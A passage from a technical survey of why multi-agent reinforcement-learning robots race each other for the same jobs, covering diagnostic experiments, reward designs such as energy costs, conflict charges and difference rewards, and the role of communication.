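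Another measure, how much one predator's move revealed about the other's, rose whenever both reacted to the same situation, even if neither responded to the other. It would also rise if two robots turned into an aisle because a new shelf had appeared there.

### Shared paths that are not races

Narrow aisles force robots together even when their targets differ. In the tunnel that Aina and Ha simulated, every robot had to take the same route to the pellets, so its approach score would have risen for everything at the far end. An analyst can reduce this error by counting approaches only after the last junction where the routes to the open jobs separate.

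Some jobs also need more than one agent. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tests language-model agents on a table of "light" and "heavy" targets. An agent takes a light target only if no other agent picks it in the same step, while a heavy target requires every agent to pick it at once. Agents that choose the same target can therefore fail or succeed depending on the target, so the log has to record each job's type.

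Even when one agent could start a job alone, two may be better. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) places four agents at the entrances to four rooms, one of which contains far more dots to collect than the others. The agents have 17 steps, too few for one agent to clear the rich room, so the best plan is for another to abandon its own room and help there. Agents trained with an earlier method earn less than this because they spread out over all four rooms, even though that looks like a sensible division of labour.

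Maps that combine many episodes can hide races or suggest a division of labour that isn't there. Kamthan drew the paths of three agents from 25 episodes on one plot and took the small overlap as a sign of "implicit spatial division". The plot doesn't show when each agent reached each point. Two paths that cross may come from different episodes, and two agents that approached one landmark from opposite sides would have left separate paths. Plotting each episode separately, along with the distance between each pair of agents over time, would show whether they converged.

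### Overlap and workload in a clean-up task

*Beyond Task Performance* (Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues, 2026) measured both overlap and division of work among boats that clear floating plastic. The paper calls this task destructive foraging because a piece of waste disappears when a boat collects it. The simulated harbour had 1,297 cells and four boats. Two fast scouts with a wide view searched for waste, and two slower collectors removed it. The waste kept drifting with the wind, and all four boats shared one map of the known pieces.

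The study compared a team of boats trained by reinforcement learning with two teams that followed hand-written rules. In one, "greedy" boats took whichever action gave the highest immediate reward. In the other, scouts searched along random paths called Lévy walks, and collectors took the shortest route to the nearest known item. Each team ran the same 100 episodes of up to 150 steps.

Coverage overlap is the share of the visible area that more than one boat can observe:

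$$CO(t)=\frac{\text{cells in view of at least two boats}}{\text{cells in view of at least one boat}}$$

If two scouts each observe 50 cells and have 13 in common, they cover 87 different cells and their overlap is 13/87, or about 0.15. The learned scouts settled at roughly this level after spreading out from their common starting area. The greedy scouts settled at about 0.10 and the random ones near zero.

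Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues attribute the greedy team's overlap to its reward, which boats earned by approaching the nearest waste. A dense patch on the shared map would then draw both collectors to the same targets. This is a plausible account of redundant racing, but the overlap figures come from the scouts and measure shared views, not shared targets. Nobody counted how often the two collectors went for the same item.

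Low overlap is not necessarily a good sign either. The random scouts barely overlapped, but they found only 82% of the waste, while the other two teams found 99%. Some overlap may have helped the learned scouts, because the waste kept moving and a second look kept the map accurate.

The researchers measured how evenly the collectors shared the work using the Gini coefficient, which can't exceed 0.5 for two boats. It began at 0.2 to 0.3 in all three teams, then fell in the learned and greedy teams but hardly changed in the random team. The learned collectors ended up sharing the work most evenly.

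The researchers attribute this to how quickly scouts found waste. In the learned and greedy teams, scouts soon found more waste than one collector could take. In the random team, only a few items were known at a time, so the closer collector took them and the other arrived too late. This counts as racing here only if some other known item was free. The greedy collectors shared the work fairly evenly even though the same patches attracted both.

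### What each cause predicts

Trajectories can show that two robots converged, but usually not why. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change something and observe what happens. The table gives the expected result of each test when the robots compete, when their racing is redundant, and when the problem is a partner that does no work.

| Test | Competition | Redundancy | Idle partner |
|---|---|---|---|
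| Send one robot to the free job | Its own return falls | Its own return stays the same or rises | No race to change |
| Remove the partner | The other robot finishes more jobs | The other robot finishes more jobs | The other robot finishes about as many as before |
| Use a scripted partner that always wins the race | The robot switches jobs, if it can observe the partner | The robot keeps losing | The team finishes more jobs |
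| Show the partner much closer to the job | The robot switches jobs | The robot carries on, if it ignores its partner | No clear prediction |
| Retrain with a shared reward | Racing becomes rarer | Racing continues | Idling continues or increases |

The first test applies the definition of competitive racing. In a simulator, the experimenter saves the state at the start of a flagged interval, then runs it many times with the robot's own choice and many times with the robot sent to the free job. The partner behaves as usual throughout. In the two-zone game with private rewards, sending the robot to the free job lowers its expected reward from 5 to 4, so the race is competitive. With a shared reward, the same change raises its expected reward from 10 to 14, so the race is redundant.

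Only the tests that change the observation or the reward have been used on agents that converge on one target. Altmann and colleagues stopped the coin chase by changing what the agents observed, without retraining them, which is good evidence that missing information caused it. Li and colleagues compared rewards for guided vehicles that crowded around the same target, though the vehicles' private reward did not depend on arriving first. Researchers developed the removal and scripted-partner tests for other questions, mostly in hunting and kitchen games. Sending one robot to the free job is a proposed test that follows from the definition of racing.

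### Choosing episodes to test

Running every test on every episode would take too long, so it helps to know where a team is likely to fail. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for disagreement between agents. An agent trained by Q-learning estimates the return from each action. Agents that share a reward should expect about the same return, so a large gap between their highest estimates is a warning sign.

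One of their tasks was a two-agent version of the landmark-covering task that Kamthan used. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5%. With separately trained networks, 8.5% of the episodes that began with a large gap failed. A large gap appeared at some point in 82% of failures, but also in 38% of the other episodes. When the agents shared a network, gaps during an episode were no more common in failures than in successes.

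Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well by itself. They acknowledge that a low reward can't distinguish the two. The gap can't either, and with private rewards it isn't a warning sign, because two robots can correctly expect different returns.

### Removing the partner

Running each robot alone shows what it can do by itself. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, used this test in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They trained small language models with a shared reward to choose from a menu of actions, such as picking up an onion, while ordinary software computed the moves. In one kitchen, each cook could reach everything it needed to make soup alone.

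The trained pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups per episode, up from 0.2 before training, but the cooks never passed anything to each other. One cook loaded onions in about 69% of its choices, and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. When the researchers tested each cook alone, they still delivered 4 and 2 soups. The reward had risen because each cook had learned the whole task, so it overstated how much they cooperated.

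In a second kitchen, where neither cook could finish a soup alone, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups and each cook by itself delivered none, so the deliveries there did depend on cooperation.

Mao and Perrault describe the first pair as one worker and one idler, which may be too strong. The second cook probably did some useful work, since the pair delivered more than the better cook did alone and about as much as the two cooks' solo totals combined. Waiting made up 72% of the second cook's choices but possibly a smaller share of its time, because waiting may take less time than other actions. Mao and Perrault checked how the cooks divided the work in only one training run.

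The same comparison would be useful in a warehouse. Suppose two robots make 20 deliveries each when working alone, but a total of 28 when working together. They have lost 12 deliveries to racing, traffic or a shortage of jobs. A longer request list would rule out the shortage, and letting the simulated robots pass through each other would rule out the traffic. The remaining loss would be a better estimate of the number of deliveries lost to racing.

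The result of a removal test also depends on the measure of success. When Mendoza Barrionuevo and colleagues removed one of the two learned collectors, the share of waste collected fell only from 98.7% to 95.1%, whereas removing a scout cut it to 87.9%. (Their results table for the smaller teams swaps the columns for waste found and waste collected, as their calculated contributions confirm.) The second collector may still have been useful, mainly by saving time, since one boat could clear nearly everything in the 150 steps available.

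Atif and Atif used a more refined version, in which a random partner takes the place of the missing one. Let $C_{12}$ be the performance of the trained pair, $C_{1R}$ and $C_{R2}$ the performance of each trained agent with a random partner, and $C_{RR}$ that of two random agents. The benefit of working as a pair is

$$B=(C_{12}-C_{RR})-(C_{1R}-C_{RR})-(C_{R2}-C_{RR})$$

In the predator hunt, two predators that hunted independently would have a *B* of zero. The two-zone game shows how *B* could apply to racing. Two robots that choose at random earn 10.5 in total on average, and a robot that always goes to A averages 12 in total with a random partner. Two robots that always go to A earn 10 together, so their *B* is −3.5. If one always goes to A and the other always goes to B, they earn 14 together and their *B* is +3.5. A negative *B* means that each robot adds less to the total when paired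 with the other than when paired with a random partner, but it doesn't show whether they compete.

### Scripted partners

A scripted partner keeps working but follows a fixed rule, so the experimenter knows exactly what the learned robot is responding to. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) trained three pursuers and one evader, then replaced the pursuers with scripts and kept the evader's policy the same. Scripted "chasers" drove straight at the evader, while "interceptors" drove to where they could cut it off.

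Over 1,000 episodes, three scripted chasers caught the evader 144 times and three scripted interceptors caught it 1,377 times, while the original learned pursuers caught it 99,700 times. The evader circled in two distinct patterns around the scripted pursuers and ranged more widely against the learned ones. Its policy had not changed, so its movements must have depended on what the pursuers did.

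Sharma and colleagues suggest using the same approach to test whether a pursuer depends on its teammates, but leave this to future work. For racing, the experimenter would keep one robot's policy fixed and pair it first with a script that always takes the contested job, then with one that always takes the other. If the robot makes the same choice both times, its choice does not depend on its partner's. However, a script may behave unlike any partner the robot met in training, so the robot's response might reflect the unfamiliar situation more than its usual reasons for racing.

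Scripted agents are also useful for checking a measurement before applying it to learned robots. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) compares learned predators with two scripted kinds. Predators that only chase the prey provide a lower bound on coordination, and predators that are also held together by simulated springs provide an upper bound. A procedure for detecting races should likewise flag two scripted robots that always take the nearest job and rarely flag two that follow a dispatcher's assignments.

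### Changing what a robot observes

The experimenter can also change only the partner's position in the robot's observation, without altering the partner itself. The false position has to put the partner clearly ahead, for example one step from the shelf, because two robots at similar distances may compete without changing course, as in the two-zone game. A robot that still drives towards the shelf as before is ignoring its partner, while one that has learned when a race is worth running should give up.

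Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, altered what simulated prey observed to find out why they form groups. Prey retrained without their neighbours' orientations still moved as a group, but the group behaviour disappeared when prey were retrained without relative positions. In a separate test in a walled area, the researchers left the trained policy unchanged and made each prey observe the nearest predator at the prey's own position. With no direction to flee in, the prey circled steadily and avoided the walls.

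Retraining shows whether robots need a piece of information to learn a behaviour, and giving the trained policy a false observation shows whether it uses that information. The false observation must be believable. A predator exactly on top of its prey is an extreme case, and a warehouse robot may react oddly to a partner that appears inside a shelf.

### Retraining under a shared reward

If racing persists because each robot gains by arriving first, it should become rarer when all robots receive the same reward. An experiment to test this should change only the reward. Atif and Atif set up such a control for their hunt. Each predator still kept its own table of values and chose its own actions, but it learned from the team's total reward instead of its own.

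Retraining produces new policies, though, and chance can change how robots divide the work from one run to the next, as it did for the hawks and doves. The experimenter therefore needs several runs under each reward. Racing can also fall because one robot stops working when the shared reward arrives anyway, which reduces deliveries too. The comparison should therefore include each robot's deliveries.

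### Mapping learned value

Mi and colleagues also developed a way to examine what a trained robot has learned about different places. They put a virtual robot, invisible to the real ones, at each point on the map and feed what it would observe into the trained networks. They then map the outputs, which can be actions or the estimated value of being at each point.

They applied it to robots that had to spread out and fill a shape, such as a star. At first the estimated value was highest in the empty centre. As robots filled the centre, the highest values moved to the edge, where there was still room. The robots had learned that an occupied place was worth less to them.

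For racing, an experimenter could make one map with the partner far away and another with the partner heading for the contested job. The two-zone game gives a rough idea of what to expect:

- With private rewards, the value of going to A falls from 10 to 5 when a rival is heading there. It stays above the 4 available at B, so the peak shrinks but doesn't move.
- With a shared reward, a robot that takes its teammate into account should value B at 14 and A at 10, so the peak moves to B.
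- A robot that can't observe its partner has the same map in both cases.
- Two robots with the best identical policy, neither of which knows where the other is going, should have two equal peaks of about 11.

Nobody seems to have used these maps to study racing. The value estimates in the shape-filling task come from a network that guides training, while a separate policy network chooses the robot's moves, so a map could correctly give the free job a higher value while the robot still drives to the contested one. The virtual robot may also stand in places that no robot reached in training, where the estimates are unreliable. An experimenter who finds a peak at the contested shelf should still send the robot to the free one and measure the reward it receives.

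## Energy costs, conflict charges and rewards for added value

Most proposed remedies for racing change the reward. Some penalize robots for wasted effort, and others reward a robot only for what it adds to the team. Any of them can be checked quickly in the two-zone game with private rewards. When a robot's rival is heading for A, the robot's expected reward is 5 for joining the race and 4 for serving B, so a remedy has to make serving B worth more than racing.

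| Remedy | Joining the rival at A | Serving B | Evidence on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | |
| Every trip costs 2 | 3 | 2 | In wide use, effect not isolated |
| A trip to A costs 3, a trip to B costs 1 | 2 | 3 | Tested on planning agents only |
| The loser of a race pays 3 | 3.5 | 4 | Tested, but with a shared reward |
| Each robot earns what it adds to the team's total | 0 | 4 | Tested on crowding, outside transport |

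### Charging for trips

An energy cost does not make serving B worth more than racing if both trips cost the same amount *c*, even though the loser of a race has used energy for nothing. Racing is worth 5 − *c* and serving B is worth 4 − *c*, so racing stays ahead by 1 however high the cost is.

Once *c* exceeds 5, a robot that expects a rival at A does best by staying where it is and earning 0. It doesn't go to B either, because the job there is worth only 4, which is less than *c*. If *c* reflects the energy a trip really uses, leaving B alone is the right decision. If the designer raised *c* only to discourage racing, the team loses a job worth doing. Two identical robots must also settle which of them stays behind. At *c* = 6, neither can gain by changing its behaviour when each goes to A with probability 0.8, so they still race in 64% of rounds.

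Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025) had to guard against this kind of idleness in *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms*. Their simulated drones relay a message to a base and all receive the same reward, a bonus for delivery minus a penalty for the whole swarm's movement. The researchers made the bonus large enough to outweigh the penalty for a demanding delivery, because with too small a bonus the drones would do best by never moving. They mention penalizing each drone only for its own movement, but did not try it.

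*Social learning in a simple task allocation game* (2017), a theoretical model of a foraging colony, also suggests that the size of the cost matters. Its agents tend to copy the most successful individuals. They become generalists when the cost of foraging is low and specialise strongly when it is intermediate. When the cost is high, they fail to coordinate and the colony cannot survive.

An energy cost can send a robot to the free job if the contested trip costs more. Let the trips cost $c_A$ and $c_B$. Against a rival at A, going to B is better when

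$$c_A-c_B>\frac{a}{2}-b$$

which is 1 in this game. This works best when only one robot faces the difference. Suppose the first robot pays 1 for either trip, while the second pays 3 to reach A and 1 to reach B. The first still prefers A, the second now prefers B, and they split. If both robots pay 3 and 1, each wants whichever zone the other avoids, and two identical policies still end up in the same zone 76% of the time.

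A higher cost usually reflects a longer distance, but a robot that is clearly farther from A already has reason to avoid the race. Robots also tend to race for jobs that are close to both of them. In the opening example, the near shelf was the shorter trip for both robots, so a charge for distance would have increased its advantage over the far one.

The detour does reduce the reward of the robot that loses a race. In the version of the game where the loser can still serve B, racing was worth 6.8 and going straight to B was worth 4. If the detour reduces the loser's reward by an extra *w*, racing is worth 6.8 − *w*/2, because each robot loses half the time. To stop the race, *w* would have to exceed 5.6, which is more than the job at B is worth.

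Energy costs cause fewer problems when robots share both the reward and the costs. If its teammate is heading for A, a robot adds 4 − *c* to the team's total by serving B and subtracts *c* by joining the race. It therefore serves B when *c* is less than 4 and otherwise stays put. However, sharing the reward removes the incentive to race even without an energy cost.

### Step costs and Altmann's repair

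Many simulators penalise time instead of energy. An agent loses a fixed amount of reward at every step, whether it moves or waits, so idling doesn't reduce the penalty. Such a penalty favours quick jobs, but it can't affect the choice between two trips that take equally long. The agents in Cardei and colleagues' simulator, STAT, received this kind of penalty and still picked the same tasks as each other.

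Altmann and colleagues' coin-collecting agents also chased each other despite a penalty of 1 per step. They had trained alone, so they had never incurred this penalty on a trip that another agent made useless. Because the penalty was the same for every step, it also gave the left agent no reason to prefer either of two equally distant coins.

For their planning agents, the researchers replaced the uniform cost with one that depends on the agent's vertical position *y*. The reward for a step became

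$$r_{\text{step}}(y)=-0.55-0.05\,y$$

and the reward for a coin stayed at 50. The change was meant to push the left agent upwards, which implies that *y* counts rows from the top. Suppose an agent in row 9 is four steps from a coin straight above it and four steps from a coin in its own row. Under the old cost, both trips cost 4. Under the new one, the trip along row 9 still costs 4, but the trip up through rows 8, 7, 6 and 5 costs 3.5, so the agent goes up.

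That was enough to stop the chase. The planning agents then shared the five coins the same way as the learned agents with the changed observation, and saved at least four steps on average.

But the formula has no term for the other agent. It worked because the designers knew that the top coin was the one the teammate would leave. If the teammate had started near the top, the same gradient would have sent both agents there. The researchers tested this position-dependent cost on the planners but not on the learned agents, so it is still only a proposed remedy for learned policies.

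The doorway that blocked both agents needed a more complicated formula, with a step reward of

$$\frac{5}{y}\sqrt[3]{\frac{x}{4}-1}\;-\;1$$

where *x* is the horizontal position. This made a longer route around the middle of one room cheaper than the direct one. One agent arrived at the door later, and both reached their targets in 16.8 steps on average instead of getting stuck.

### Drones that learn from their battery levels

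*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, by Changling Li and Ying Li (accepted by a journal in December 2024, preprint May 2026), is the most detailed study of energy in this kind of work. It concerns drones that inspect wind turbines. Each mission has several tasks at random points on a grid and as many drones as tasks. A task needs one to five steps of work, and several drones can work on different parts of it at the same time. A mission succeeds when all the tasks are finished and every drone has enough charge to return to base.

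The energy model is based on the physics of flight, with terms for mass, drag, air density and rotor size. After scaling, flying uses 2.5 units of energy per step, hovering uses 4, and the inspection equipment adds 3 when a drone hovers. Waiting at the base uses no energy. A full battery holds 1,800 units and an episode lasts at most 600 steps, so a drone could fly for the whole episode without running out.

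Each drone has its own Q-network and observes the positions, latest actions and battery levels of all the drones, as well as the work left on each task. The private reward for drone *k* is

$$R_k=\begin{cases}E_k+\alpha\,B_k/B & \text{if all tasks are done and every drone can return}\\ E_k-\beta & \text{if all tasks are done but some drone cannot return}\\ E_k & \text{if any task is unfinished}\end{cases}$$

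where $E_k$ is the progress that the drone's own action made on the tasks, $B_k/B$ is the share of its battery that remains, and α and β are weights. The battery terms count only once all the tasks are finished. Until then, a drone pays nothing directly for flying to a task that another drone is about to complete.

The wasted flight reduces the final bonus only slightly. Ten steps of flying use 25 units, about 1.4% of the battery. Ignoring discounting, α would have to be 72 for the lost bonus to equal the reward for one step of work.

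The shared reward in the comparison comes from an earlier model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Execution in Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, gave every drone a reward for the whole team's progress, a final bonus based on the team's average battery level, and a penalty for each drone without enough charge to get home.

On a 5×5 grid with two to ten tasks, the two rewards led to similar success rates, which approached 100% as task density increased. Drones with private rewards needed fewer steps in all five cases, most clearly with six and eight tasks. The researchers then enlarged the grid in stages to 8×8 and raised the number of drones and tasks from 10 to 26. With private rewards, success stayed close to 100% and missions took only slightly longer. With the shared reward, success fell sharply and missions ran close to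 the 600-step limit.

Li and Li attribute the difference to credit assignment. This is plausible for a team of 26, but the grid grew along with the team, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of more drones from those of longer flights. They also chose the training settings using the private-reward version with four tasks, which may have favoured that version.

Private reward was also less likely to cause harmful racing here than in the two-zone game. Two drones at a task with four steps of work left can each earn 2 and finish it in half the time. The second to arrive wastes its trip only if the work is nearly done. Li and Li expected private rewards to create "a sense of competition", but they measured success rates and steps, not how often drones flew to the same task. The study is good evidence that private rewards can scale better in divisible work, but it does not show whether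 the battery terms reduced racing or even saved energy, because every version of the model included them.

### Has anyone isolated the energy penalty?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of an energy penalty on racing. Researchers would have to train the same team with and without the penalty, change nothing else, and count the races.

Designers usually add several terms to the reward at once. *Adaptive Vision-Based Coverage Optimization in Mobile Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) trains mobile sensors with three penalties: a small one for distance moved, one for moves that don't improve coverage, and one for entering an area that neighbours already cover. If the sensors spread out, the overlap penalty is the more likely cause, but the distance penalty could have contributed. The robot-team planner in *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent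 PPO* likewise combines a penalty for each step with an equal reward for every robot, which is meant to prevent competition.

*VIKI-R* (2025), a system that plans for several robots, isolates the effect of penalizing unnecessary steps. On difficult tasks similar to those in training, its accuracy was 8.0% without the penalty and 96.0% with it. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy rose from 7.1% to 46.8%. The penalty also shortened plans from about two steps too long to almost exactly the right length. These effects are large, but they concern plan quality and don't show whether separately controlled robots race each other for work.

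*The Energy Society* comes closest to testing how energy affects collisions, but its simulation uses language models instead of trained robot policies. One experiment removed the extra energy charge on larger models. All five agents then stayed active and typically attempted a job in each of the 30 rounds, which gave them more chances to collide. The paper suggests that agents with plenty of energy have less reason to avoid collisions. That may be true, but more active agents would cause more collisions anyway.

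### Charging the loser

A conflict charge applies only when robots race for the same job. Suppose it subtracts *k* from the loser's reward. Each racing robot loses half the time, so racing at A is worth 5 − *k*/2. Serving B is still worth 4, so once *k* exceeds 2, a robot whose rival goes to A does better by serving B. Splitting up is then a Nash equilibrium.

The charge doesn't determine which robot goes to which zone. Suppose the two robots run identical policies, can't communicate, and each learn from their own reward. Each goes to A with probability *p*. Their behaviour settles where both zones are worth the same:

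$$p\left(5-\tfrac{k}{2}\right)+(1-p)\,10 \;=\; 4p+(1-p)\left(2-\tfrac{k}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the expected reward at A and the right side is the expected reward at B, where two robots would also race and the loser would also pay. With a charge of 3, the equation becomes

$$10-6.5\,p=0.5+3.5\,p,\qquad p=0.95$$

So each robot still goes to A 95% of the time. They collide in 90.5% of rounds, because both choose A in 0.95² = 90.25% and both choose B in 0.05² = 0.25%. They split in only 9.5% of rounds, even though the charge has made splitting an equilibrium.

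For any charge of at least 2, the solution is

$$p=\frac{16+k}{14+2k}$$

| Charge | Each robot goes to A | Both in the same zone | Average value of jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 90.5% | 10.37 |
| 6 | 85% | 74% | 10.90 |
| 14 | 71% | 59% | 11.14 |
| 50 | 58% | 51% | 10.89 |

With a charge of 14, the robots get the best result that identical policies can reach without communicating, but this is still far below the 14 they would earn by always splitting. A higher charge makes them avoid A too often, and the team does worse.

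A much smaller charge is enough if the robots can tell who is ahead. If the first robot wins 60% of races to A, racing is worth 6 − 0.4*k* to it and 4 − 0.6*k* to the second robot. Any charge makes the second robot prefer B, while the first keeps preferring A until the charge reaches 5. Conflict charges therefore work much better for robots that observe each other's positions than for robots that can't tell which of them is ahead.

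### Cardei's penalty experiment

Cardei and colleagues tested a conflict charge in STAT, with five agents and 12 tasks on a 10×6 grid. They retrained three algorithms with the reward

$$r_{\text{train}}=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda N_{\text{loss}}$$

where $N_{\text{loss}}$ is the number of agents that lose their chosen task to another agent at that step. They compared λ = 0 with λ = 1, using the same five random seeds, task layouts and amount of training. When they scored the trained teams, they left the charge out, so both versions faced the same measure.

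| Algorithm | How it chooses actions | Fall in conflict rate | Rate that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDQN | One central controller | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | Separately, after training on a combined team value | 11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | Separately, after training separately | 3.8% | 0.233 |

Forced idling fell too, but the task return changed by less than 0.4% for every algorithm, partly because there was little waste to remove. The teams had only 12 tasks and needed roughly 20 steps, so even the largest of these reductions was less than half a conflict per episode. The charge was also small. A lost choice already lost the agent a step, worth 1 point, and λ = 1 only doubled that penalty, while finishing a task typically earned 30 points or more.

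The choice of algorithm affected the number of conflicts more than the charge did. With the charge in place, IQL still had about three times as many conflicts as FDQN. Conflicts fell most under the central controller and least for the agents that trained separately. This would make sense if a charge helps only when the learner can work out whose choices clashed. However, three algorithms are too few to establish that pattern, and a fall of 3.8% over five seeds may be due to chance.

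All of these agents shared the team's reward and, as the formula is written, the charge too. The experiment therefore tested a conflict charge on redundant choices. The charge in the two-zone game, which falls only on the loser and has to exceed a private gain, remains a proposal.

*Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets* (2026) also penalizes crowding. It gives all the trucks in a fleet one reward, which falls when many of them start charging with their batteries still fairly full. Every learning algorithm in the comparison uses this reward, so the results don't show what the penalty achieves. Li and colleagues' potential-field reward for guided vehicles, which is smaller near a target that another vehicle is approaching, was tested directly and raised the share of targets reached.

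### Charging for the harm to others

A fixed charge is hard to set because the right amount depends on what the jobs are worth. The designer can instead charge each agent for how much it reduces the others' rewards. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, tried this on 640 simulated agents that move around a ring of 64 patches. Some of the agents produce a resource, all of them consume it, and everyone on a patch suffers from crowding. Each agent learns separately, from its own payoff.

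When only the producers learned, they gathered on the richest patches, and the group's total payoff fell from 2,199 under random movement to 1,759. The benefit from the resource hardly changed, but losses from crowding rose from 352 to 858. Charging agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the lost payoff.

In this model, an agent on a patch with *n* agents loses *n*/20 per unit of time to crowding. A newcomer to a patch of 30 therefore loses 1.55 and adds 1.5 to the others' total loss. Without the charge, its reward leaves out almost half of the total harm.

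The same calculation gives the size of the charge in the two-zone game. A robot that joins a rival at A expects to earn 5 but cuts the rival's expected reward from 10 to 5, so it is charged 5 and left with 0. If it goes to B instead, it doesn't reduce the rival's reward, so it isn't charged and keeps its 4.

### Paying for added value

The difference reward reaches the same figures without calculating the harm separately. It pays a robot the team's value with the robot present, minus the team's value without it:

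$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

Here *z* is what all the robots do, $z_{-i}$ is the same with robot *i* taken out, and *G* is the total value of the jobs done.

| | Teammate at A | Teammate at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes to A** | 10 − 10 = 0 | 14 − 4 = 10 |
| **Robot goes to B** | 14 − 10 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

A robot would add nothing by joining its teammate at A, because the teammate would do the job anyway. The robot therefore goes to B, where it adds 4.

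A shared reward creates the same incentives. With the teammate at A, the robot receives 14 for going to B and 10 for racing, which is also a gap of 4. The difference reward only subtracts what the team would have earned without the robot, which the robot's choice can't affect. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a reward "factored" if an agent that raises its own reward can never lower the team's value. Both rewards are factored, but the difference reward is usually easier to learn from. In the earlier example of a robot with 99 teammates, the subtraction would remove all the noise from their deliveries.

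Rewarding each robot for the value it adds doesn't break ties between two identical policies, though. The zones are worth the same when 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, so *p* is again 5/7 and the robots still choose the same zone 59% of the time.

*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 1999 paper by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, is an early source for this reward. They call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man learns what the world would be like without him. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a wider family of such rewards, including one that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of with its absence.

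Wolpert and colleagues tested it on a problem that resembles racing. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. The value of a night with *y* visitors is proportional to

$$y\,e^{-y/6}$$

which peaks at six visitors and then falls. The researchers compared three rewards. One split each night's value equally among its visitors, one gave every agent the total for the week, and the third was the difference reward.

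The equal split has the same flaw as private reward in the two-zone game. A night with six visitors is worth 2.21 and a night with seven is worth 2.18, so the seventh visitor lowers the total by about 0.03 but still collects a share of 0.31. Teams rewarded by equal split did badly and got worse as they learned. Teams with the difference reward converged to the best possible result. Teams rewarded with the shared total also reached that result, but took more than four times as long when only one night counted and more than 30 times as long when all seven did. These results are averages over 50 runs.

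The bar experiment tests whether the difference reward reduces crowding, but its agents make only one choice a week and don't travel. The reward should therefore be seen as a promising proposal for transport robots that race each other.

### What the calculation has to know

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the team's value and a record of what everyone did, though sometimes a small part of the record is enough. In the bar problem, an agent's difference reward depends only on attendance on the night it chose, whereas the shared total depends on attendance on all seven nights. A warehouse robot would need to know which teammates were heading for its job. A simulator can supply this information during training, and the robot doesn't need the reward after it is deployed.

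Wolpert and colleagues remove an agent by "clamping" it, which means setting its part of the record to a fixed null value and leaving everything else as it was. They don't work out how the other agents would have behaved without it. The calculation therefore needs little computing power, but the method can cause agents to race each other for work again.

Suppose both robots go to A, the first wins, and the designer calculates the team's value from the list of deliveries. Deleting the first robot's entries removes a delivery worth 10, so that robot receives 10 and the second receives 0. Over many races, each robot averages 5, as it did with private rewards. The list doesn't show that the second robot would have served A if the first had been absent. To get the correct reward of 0, the designer has to calculate the value from the zones the robots chose, or rerun the simulation without each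 robot in turn. Reruns are more realistic, but they add one simulation per robot to every episode.

The researchers knew that clamping could mislead when agents strongly affect each other, so they designed a second experiment to test this. Each "leader" had two "followers" that always went to the bar on the same night as the leader. In the worst case they could construct, agents that each received their own difference reward did badly and got worse. After 500 weeks, the program began grouping agents whose choices were most closely correlated into threes and giving each group one difference reward. Performance then rose quickly to the best possible level.

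Two robots that often head for the same jobs could form such a group. In the two-zone game, the team earns nothing without the two robots, so each would receive 10 if they race and 14 if they split up, even if the designer had only the list of deliveries.

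## Communication and shared intentions

The second robot in the opening example would have avoided its detour if it had learned in time that the first robot was going to the near shelf. A message can supply that information directly, but it prevents a race only if the robot that receives it then has a reason to go somewhere else.

### What a message has to carry

In the two-zone game, the useful message is "I am taking A". It names a job, and it has to arrive before the other robot commits to one.

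Under purely private rewards, this message doesn't change either robot's choice, because a robot that knows its rival is going to A still expects 5 from racing and 4 from serving B. Even if both robots send the message and believe it, they both go to A and earn a total of 10.

Under a shared reward, the same message is enough to coordinate the robots. The robot that receives it can expect 10 at A and 14 at B, so it goes to B. Two identical robots that couldn't communicate averaged 11.14 at best, but with the message they earn 14 every time. Communication can therefore solve coordination problems on its own, while competition also requires a change in incentives.

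A message can sometimes help robots with private rewards. If B is worth 6, a robot whose rival has claimed A does better at B, where it earns 6 instead of the 5 it would get at A. Without messages, two identical robots that learn from their own rewards would each settle on choosing A seven times in eight, and the team would average 11.25. When one robot claims A, the team earns 16.

Two identical robots may also send the same claim at the same moment, which leaves the conflict unresolved. They need a rule for ties, such as giving priority to the lowest robot number or using the random ranking that Patil and colleagues used.

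A claim quickly loses value as it is delayed. In the invented trace from earlier, robot 2 drove towards job X for five steps before turning back to Y, wasting 10 moves. A claim that reached the robot at step 3 would have cut the waste to 6 moves, and a claim at step 0 would have prevented it.

### Learned messages with a gate

Agents can also learn for themselves what to send and when. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, introduced an early system of this kind, IC3Net. Each agent keeps a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates from its observations and incoming messages. A small network called a gate decides whether the agent shares this memory at the next step. Agent *j* receives

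$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\,C\sum_{j'\neq j} g_{j'}\,h_{j'}$$

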